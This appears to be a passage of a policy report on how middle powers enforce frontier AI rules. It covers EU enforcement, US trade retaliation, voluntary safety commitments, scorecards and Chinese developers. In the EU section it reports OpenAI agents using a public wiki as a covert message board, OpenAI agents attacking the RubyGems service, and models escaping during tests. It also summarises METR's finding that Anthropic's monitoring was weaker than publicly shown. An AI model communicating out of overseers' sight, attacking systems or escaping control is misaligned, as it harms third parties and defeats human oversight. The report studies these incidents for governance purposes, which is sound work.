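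Frontier developers stay out of some countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China, but the main reason is its rivalry with the United States rather than any request from Beijing for safety tests.

An older technology dispute in Canada suggests how an AI company might leave a market only in part. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there since August 2023, because a new law would have made it pay publishers, but it kept everything else running. Google, whose search engine is much less useful without news, agreed to pay about C$100 million a year. An AI developer that disliked a country's rule on image generation could similarly drop that feature there. It would be much harder to avoid a rule on how models are trained by dropping a feature, because every feature depends on the training.

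### The EU's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent information requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most of this first round looks like pressure on companies that had not been talking to the office. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

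While nobody enforced the Act's copyright rules, many developers published little or nothing of the training-data summary it requires. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

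On safety, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

But on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report about it. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. On 11 September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May.

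That day Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents before.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

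OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

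Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission would win, because both companies' models escaped during tests and the Act exempts testing before release. On a strict reading, the Act gives the EU no authority over such a test in California.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's own 2025 guidelines give this view some support, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, well before release. The safety chapter that OpenAI and Anthropic signed also covers risks before a model goes on sale. But guidelines and a voluntary code cannot extend a law, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

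The outcome matters to other middle powers because much of the danger now arises before release. If the Commission's reading is upheld, a host government can use access to its market to ask about a company's internal conduct. If it is rejected, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover that conduct or rely on Washington to oversee it.

#### Access for European testers

European officials have already seen one apparent case of compliance on frontier safety. Before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier then warned that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. Virkkunen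 also said access would "become mandatory" where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández.

By 10 September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The approaching deadline probably helped ENISA get access, but the timing does not prove it. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA before the US export-control order disrupted the talks in June, and it had a commercial reason to help European agencies defend their networks.

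#### A slow ladder

The EU has acted more slowly than Indonesia did with its block. In an official guide, the European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as a "first tool of choice". After those come formal requests, evaluations, and usually a structured dialogue in which the company can offer binding commitments before the Commission orders anything. A company that cooperates at every step could keep selling for many months while officials decide whether it broke the rules.

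An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to use all its enforcement powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. It also calls on the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computing use and test results, because the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. The second demand is more useful, since a quick penalty based on wrong information would help nobody. But waiting is also risky. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first choices will shape whether developers take the code seriously or treat it as a gesture.

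### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but companies' conduct since then provides almost no evidence of how they would respond to an order to stop a violation. They have had little to resist. When the act took effect, the science ministry opened a help desk for companies and said that during the grace period it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The grace period could end as early as January 2027.

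In July 2023, South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI only 3.6 million won, under $3,000, for failing to report a leak. The same leak had prompted the Italian order, which interrupted OpenAI's service in Italy for four weeks.

### What Washington has done in return

A host government has to consider the American reaction as well as the company's. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States investigate foreign practices it considers unfair to American business and then impose tariffs. The United States has also broken off talks, imposed visa bans and made public threats. The table separates what Washington carried out at the time from what it only threatened.

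| Date | What it objected to | American response | Form | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada's digital services tax | Breaks off trade talks | Carried out | No |
| July–August 2025 | Brazilian court orders to social networks, among other things | Section 301 investigation and a 50% tariff on many goods | Carried out | No |
| August 2025 | The EU's code of practice | Accuses the Commission of forcing American companies to sign | Criticism | Yes |
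| August 2025 | Digital taxes and regulations in general | Tariffs and limits on chip exports | Threat | No |
| December 2025 | EU fines and rules for technology companies | Fees or restrictions on named European companies | Threat | No |
| December 2025 | Europeans' role in rules on online content | Visa bans on five people | Carried out | No |
| January 2026 | A possible British ban on X over Grok | A State Department official says "nothing is off the table" | Threat | Yes |
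| July 2026 | An EU fine on Google under competition rules | Tariffs | Threat | No |

None of the retaliatory measures carried out was a response to a rule on frontier AI. The cases about AI involved only words, and the British one concerned sexual images on a social network. Britain continued its investigation anyway. Frontier safety rules may attract less retaliation because they cost American companies much less than digital taxes do, or because hardly any government has enforced one yet. The second explanation is enough on its own, so the lack of retaliation is weak evidence that governments could enforce these rules without provoking it.

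#### Canada's tax

Canada gave way fastest. Its tax, worth billions of dollars, took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments, covering sales back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump ended trade talks on 27 June. Two days later Canada dropped the tax, and talks resumed. Less than four months later, in October, he broke them off again over a television advertisement that the province of Ontario had paid for.

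Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had more to lose than almost any other country. Britain kept its own digital services tax when it made a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. Later that year, the United States suspended work under the two countries' technology agreement, partly because of that tax, but Britain lost much less than Canada would have risked.

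#### Clauses in trade deals

In November 2025, as part of a wider trade deal, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way. The text names network fees and online platform rules but does not mention AI safety. South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule two months later.

The promise could still cause trouble because the law requires only large foreign companies, many of them American, to appoint a local representative. A US official could call that discrimination, although the ministry can already reach Korean companies directly. The more strictly South Korea enforces the law, the more likely someone in Washington is to make that argument. South Korea could prepare by applying the same tests and penalties to LG and Naver as to Google.

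Malaysia had made a similar concession in October 2025, when it promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies, but it blocked Grok three months later. A government can evidently accept limits on taxing technology companies and still act against images of abused children, which few American politicians would defend in public.

#### Visa bans and named companies

The visa bans of December 2025 targeted five people who have regulated or monitored the companies. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the bloc's online content law. The other four, including Imran Ahmed, worked for organisations that campaign against hate speech and disinformation. Ahmed runs the group that later counted Grok's images. The State Department accused all five of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

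Washington loses almost nothing by imposing such a ban, and it affects the people whose evidence a small regulator depends on. A researcher who hopes to work in California may now hesitate before testifying against a Californian company. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because there is no record of the reports that people decide not to write.

In the same month, the US trade representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions, including Mistral. A country with a promising developer therefore has more to lose. An American restriction on Mistral would hurt one of the few alternatives that could make a European ban on an American model bearable.

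#### Whether the threats worked on the EU

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not its enforcement against frontier developers. American pressure was only one reason for the postponement; many European companies wanted it too. In the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Office's powers began, the EU's action against technology companies included billions of euros in fines, Fortune (2026) reported. American threats have therefore not stopped the EU from using its laws, though they may have made it more careful about when it does.

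Trump's position has also weakened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them. He can still impose tariffs under Section 301, but only after an investigation, which gives the other side time to negotiate. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that EU leaders hoped the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would make a global agreement on AI more likely. A months-long procedure is less frightening than the threat of tariffs overnight, but allies that depend on American troops will still take either seriously.

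### What makes a company comply

In the clearest cases, the companies lost users quickly. OpenAI lost its Italian users before it had made any changes, and xAI lost its Indonesian and Malaysian users within about two weeks of the first widespread complaints. Each company then had to act to get its users back. Under the EU's procedure, a company keeps its customers while it argues its case, so it benefits financially from every month of delay.

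But governments acted fast in those cases because the harm was easy to see in the pictures Grok had made. A government that suspects a developer of skipping safety tests has no such evidence, and if it blocks the model on suspicion alone, it will anger users in its own country and probably lose in court. Governments acted quickly over Grok while the public was outraged, so that case cannot show whether the speed or the outrage mattered more.

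Outrage also weakens a company's support at home. American politicians were divided over Grok. California investigated and the Senate passed a bill, while the State Department warned Britain. A company gets much firmer support from home when the complaint is about a tax. Middle powers are therefore more likely to succeed with a demand that has American supporters, and incident reporting now has some, including Trump's task force.

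Market size mattered less than Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect would suggest. Malaysia has about 35 million people, and OpenAI was earning very little in Italy. A small market is enough to make a company meet a demand that costs little, but these cases don't show that Malaysia could have made xAI spend a billion dollars on testing.

A company is more likely to comply when it can easily make a separate version for the countries that demand a change, but then only those countries benefit. X could block one kind of image only in some countries, and OpenAI could ask only Italians their age. When a demand concerns something the company does once for the whole world, such as securing its model weights, the company must choose between changing its conduct everywhere and holding the product back. Meta's treatment of its Llama models shows that some companies will hold the product back, at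 least when the dispute is over training data.

These findings rest on a handful of cases, and the selection is skewed toward public disputes, which leave records. A company that quietly complies does not make the news, and neither does a government that drops a plan under private pressure from the US government. Most of the cases also come from content and privacy law, where regulators have had decades to develop their powers and judges know what counts as a violation.

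Most of the demands also asked companies to add a form, a filter or a report, none of which slows down work on better models. No host government in these cases told a frontier developer to postpone a launch because it had failed a safety test, or to stop a training run. A delay of even a month could make a developer lose its lead over a rival, and avoiding that delay might matter more to it than a year's sales in Italy or Malaysia.

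## Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce?

Most of the leading American developers have published the safety documents they promised to foreign governments. They have been less reliable in keeping promises that could delay a product or limit what they build next, and several have loosened those promises.

Supporters of voluntary norms expect companies to keep their promises, even without the threat of a fine, to protect their reputations and retain staff and customers. An engineer who joined a company for its caution may leave if it drops its safeguards, and a bank may prefer a supplier with a good record. Critics say these pressures last only until keeping a promise requires a sacrifice. Both sides can explain why a company would publish a promise that requires little of it, so the most useful cases are those in which keeping the promise required a sacrifice.

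### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. By February 2025 the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed 20 companies.

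*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would:

- assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
- not develop or release the model "at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold

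The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous model and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so the promise not to release one is less strict than it sounds. The text also gives host governments little access to information. Companies are asked to share what is too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", but the only ones named are their home governments and bodies those governments appoint. An American developer could keep its word while telling the US government much more than it told the British or South Korean government.

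*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve of the signatories had published a framework by late 2025. It lists six that had not: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The study of Chinese policy counts eight, and the difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which appear on neither of Stelling and colleagues' lists. Mistral had published nothing even though its own government hosted the summit that served as the deadline. All the leading American developers had published a framework, though xAI had only a draft in February and finished it in August.

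An earlier promise had no deadline, so nobody could say whether the companies that hadn't kept it had broken it or were just slow. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release later that year.

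### What companies promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

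The developers' firmest promise is to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Host governments' laws barely cover those stages, so the promise would be valuable if anyone could check that it was kept. The developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks.

The wording on outside testing is much softer. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that refuses outside testers today could keep refusing them.

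The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, but set no date. They also recognised the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the official Dutch version list verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the official Canadian version omits the word.

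The newest promises are even weaker. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, which organises policy conferences in Britain, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ditchley (2026) says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and describes participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies as contributors. However, LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the same companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A government that wanted to hold a company to these principles would first have to find out whether the company had agreed to them.

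| Promise | Deadline | Document the public can look for | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None | None | Four developers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | February 2025 | A safety framework from each company | 16, later 20 |
| Paris, November 2026 | None | Evaluation results in a shared repository | Ten on the first list |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None | None | Contributors or signatories, depending on the account |

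### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to score companies on their promises. Their results look similar from a distance, but they answer different questions.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their White House commitments | OpenAI, 83.3% | Mean of 53.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
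| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Eight companies' safety practices overall | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ | Median of D | Alibaba Cloud, D− |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines promises made to a home government, but these cover much the same conduct as later promises made abroad. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

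Companies did best where a promise suited them anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which its own company scores rule out.)

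A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, because describing its security would help thieves. The study also has no earlier measurement, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what any company did.

Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, so their study is better evidence of what companies have promised than of what they do. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers gave less credit for phrases like "we may consider". The standard is deliberately high, but a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

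Companies outside the leading group scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework, while OpenAI makes no such promise. SaferAI, the group behind the study, helped G42 write that framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. That would fit the critics' view, since a company doesn't have to act on a threshold for dangerous models if it never builds one.

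The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of outside experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the panel used published material and a questionnaire that some companies answered. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people.

The rankings sometimes differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which also counts factors such as safety research, puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. All these scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a company could improve its score by writing more without changing anything else it does.

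### Google and the missing safety report

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened it to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that reports a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller report on 28 April. It said the March version was an "experimental" release and that it had already run its own safety tests.

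In August, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company told *Time* that it was fulfilling its public commitments, among them the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model. It said AISI had received the model only after the March release.

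A breach is hard to prove from the text of the commitments. They require companies to assess risks before deploying a model, which Google says it did, and to explain how outsiders take part in the assessment, if at all. They set no deadline for a report on each model and do not define "deploy". But Google's explanation would let any company postpone its report for as long as it called a product "experimental", even if millions of people could use it.

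The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested its models. Public pressure got a little more information out of Google, which gave *Time* the names of some testers.

### When keeping a promise became expensive

xAI's framework is a harder case for supporters of voluntary norms. Its February 2025 draft included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and it published no model card at the time even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final framework, in August, no longer contained the thresholds. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test the company's safeguards.

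Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025, as Stelling and colleagues show by comparing two versions. The newer one lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify its releases by citing the others' models while the total risk kept rising. The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible.

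In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The change is hard to reconcile with its commitment in Seoul not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic published a long explanation, arguing that it made little sense for one developer to pause while its rivals raced ahead.

The argument is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' case. If competition can make it unwise for a careful company to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage, foreign governments cannot rely on such promises from individual companies and need a rule that binds competing companies too.

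Pressure from staff has had mixed results. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and within days OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. That month it also disbanded the team working on the control of future AI systems. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, but people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received it. OpenAI could easily drop a contract clause, but giving the team that computing power would have left less for work on the company's next products.

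### What an invited reviewer can find

Anthropic has let METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine unpublished material. On 20 October 2026 METR released its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims it did not intend was low.

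METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study, but a scorecard based on public documents could not have revealed this weakness.

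In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

Five days after the assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its expectations for future models, so METR's work may not have prompted the statement. The filing adds a form of enforcement that the Seoul commitments lack, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors. But American courts and officials apply that law, and they do so to protect investors.

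Foreign governments still can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but the company under review decided what to remove. Stelling and colleagues read 12 frameworks, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

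A Canadian official can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Canada's safety institute could ask to read the full version in confidence, as AISI already handles secrets of this kind. The US government might object, as it did in September over AISI's access to unreleased models. A company can also avoid outside review by not inviting any reviewers.

### What makes a promise checkable

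A deadline is the easiest thing to add. The Seoul commitments had one, so outsiders could count the companies that missed it. Like the Paris Call, the September accord in Washington began without dates, but the companies agreed to some about two months later. Governments that signed the Paris Call could ask for dates too, starting with a deadline for each company to put its first results in the shared repository.

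A promise also needs to name a document and the event that makes it due. Outsiders can't look up whether a company has "managed risks" the way they can see that a model card is missing. If Google had promised a report on the day the public could first use a model, calling the release experimental would not have changed when the report was due.

Someone outside the company then has to check whether it does what the document says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) examines reviews of this kind, which Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic's reviewers would check whether staff had followed the procedures but not whether the safeguards worked. A better agreement would let reviewers judge both, publish their conclusion and say how much the company had removed from the published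 text.

Lawmakers can turn a voluntary practice into a legal requirement, as California did with safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to companies in several countries. California made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2026. Companies that already had frameworks could hardly call the requirement unworkable, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

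The law also deals with two weaknesses of the voluntary version. It requires a report with each new frontier model, which addresses the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer must also give reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework, which would have required xAI to explain why its thresholds had disappeared.

But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says only what it "may" do can hardly break its framework. A middle power that copies the Californian law should therefore set some of the framework's contents itself, such as measurable thresholds and a named person with the authority to stop a release.

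## Do the channels reach Chinese developers?

Rules that bind only American developers may send users to Chinese ones. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. OpenRouter lets software developers choose among many companies' models. Its customers probably care more about price than most AI users do, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of China's share of all AI use. But it does show how quickly customers can switch once a cheaper model is good enough.

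Middle powers can pressure a Chinese company over its app much as they would an American company, but they have little control over a model that people have already downloaded. Beijing could act earlier, but it has written its rules mainly for users in China.

### What Beijing requires

China has no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but it has binding rules for particular services. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

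China requires tests before release, which US federal policy leaves voluntary. But a model could pass China's tests and still help a criminal hack a hospital in Osaka, because the tests mostly look for other risks. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and expects a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China has so far viewed model safety mainly in terms of regime security.

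The 2023 measures also exempt companies that do not serve the public in mainland China, so a developer could avoid them by offering a product only abroad. Because the measures regulate services, they are poorly suited to model weights that anyone can copy. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is closer to middle powers' concerns, including loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

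New legislation could fill these gaps. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. The plan seems to have advanced since March, when, according to Caixin, the justice minister promised only faster research into such legislation. A life-cycle standard could cover training and the release of weights, where host governments are weakest.

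The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, also published an essay in November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind any company, but foreign diplomats can now quote a party journal instead of a Western campaign group.

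### What to ask of Beijing, and where

A middle power's most useful request would be for China to test models for dangerous abilities before their developers publish the weights, including models never offered to the Chinese public. It could also ask for early warning of serious incidents and a few weeks for its own institute to test a model before the weights come out. None of these requests would require China to accept foreign inspectors.

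Beijing has not settled its own policy on open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's speech in July encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. The same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. Such limits could slow the spread of dangerous models but would cut off foreign businesses that had chosen Chinese models as protection against Washington. Middle powers should therefore ask Beijing, as well as Washington, for notice of any cut-off.

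Middle powers have some influence because Beijing wants their support. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), argues that China has to court other countries while the United States already has a network of allies. But middle powers have less to withhold from China, because export controls already cover Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. Relaxing those controls would need Washington's agreement.

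China takes part in several forums that middle powers also attend. It signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the Paris summit's statement in 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. It belongs to the G20, where Britain will propose its four principles in 2027. China also promotes UN talks on AI and its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that Chinese engagement may have been more performance than substance. A narrow request would test that, because Beijing could grant it without signing another declaration.

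Standards bodies are a slower route. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 concern particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing, so most of this work has little to do with frontier safety. But China has worked with several other countries to draft an international guideline on the risks of generative AI. Middle powers that send engineers to standards meetings could press for common ways to test a model before its developer releases the weights.

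### A company that moved to Singapore

Beijing's authority over a company can extend beyond the company's move abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, and in December Meta bought it for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the purchase.

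China's one-line order prohibited foreign investment in Manus "in accordance with laws and regulations", according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Trivium China complained in *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the announcement did not explain the basis for China's jurisdiction. In *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the law firm O'Melveny infers from the issuing office that officials used the 2021 rules on reviewing foreign investment for national security. The firm notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which let officials disregard the company's new address.

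Export controls or data rules could have supported an investigation, but O'Melveny explains that neither would have let regulators reverse a sale. The firm calls this China's first use of the investment rules against a completed deal.

China also had leverage over Manus's founders. It had barred two of them from leaving the country since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. In June, early investors were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). By August, Manus had announced that it would operate independently again (China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026)).

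The order concerned ownership, not safety, and Manus built its agents largely on other companies' models. Still, a middle power that persuades a Chinese developer to move may not become the company's only home state. The new host can regulate the offices and staff on its soil, but Beijing may still claim authority over technology first developed in China and over founders who return to visit. The Manus case suggests that Beijing could enforce a safety rule on Chinese companies abroad if it chose to.

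### Blocking an app

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, which had forced OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

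DeepSeek behaved differently in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in mid-February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice and admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean law. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which DeepSeek sent to a company linked to ByteDance.

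Downloads of the app resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they were suspended. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts to that company, written a privacy policy for Korea, added an age check and given users a way to keep their prompts out of training. People who already had the app could use it throughout the suspension.

Even in Italy, DeepSeek did not refuse every demand. The country's competition authority investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. A Chinese developer will evidently accept a host country's authority when the changes are easy to make, as OpenAI did. None of these cases tested whether a Chinese developer would delay a model for safety reasons.

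Other governments limited their own use of DeepSeek. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices in early 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. These bans protect official data but put little pressure on a company whose app is free. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning also did not cover open DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

### Who answers for downloaded weights

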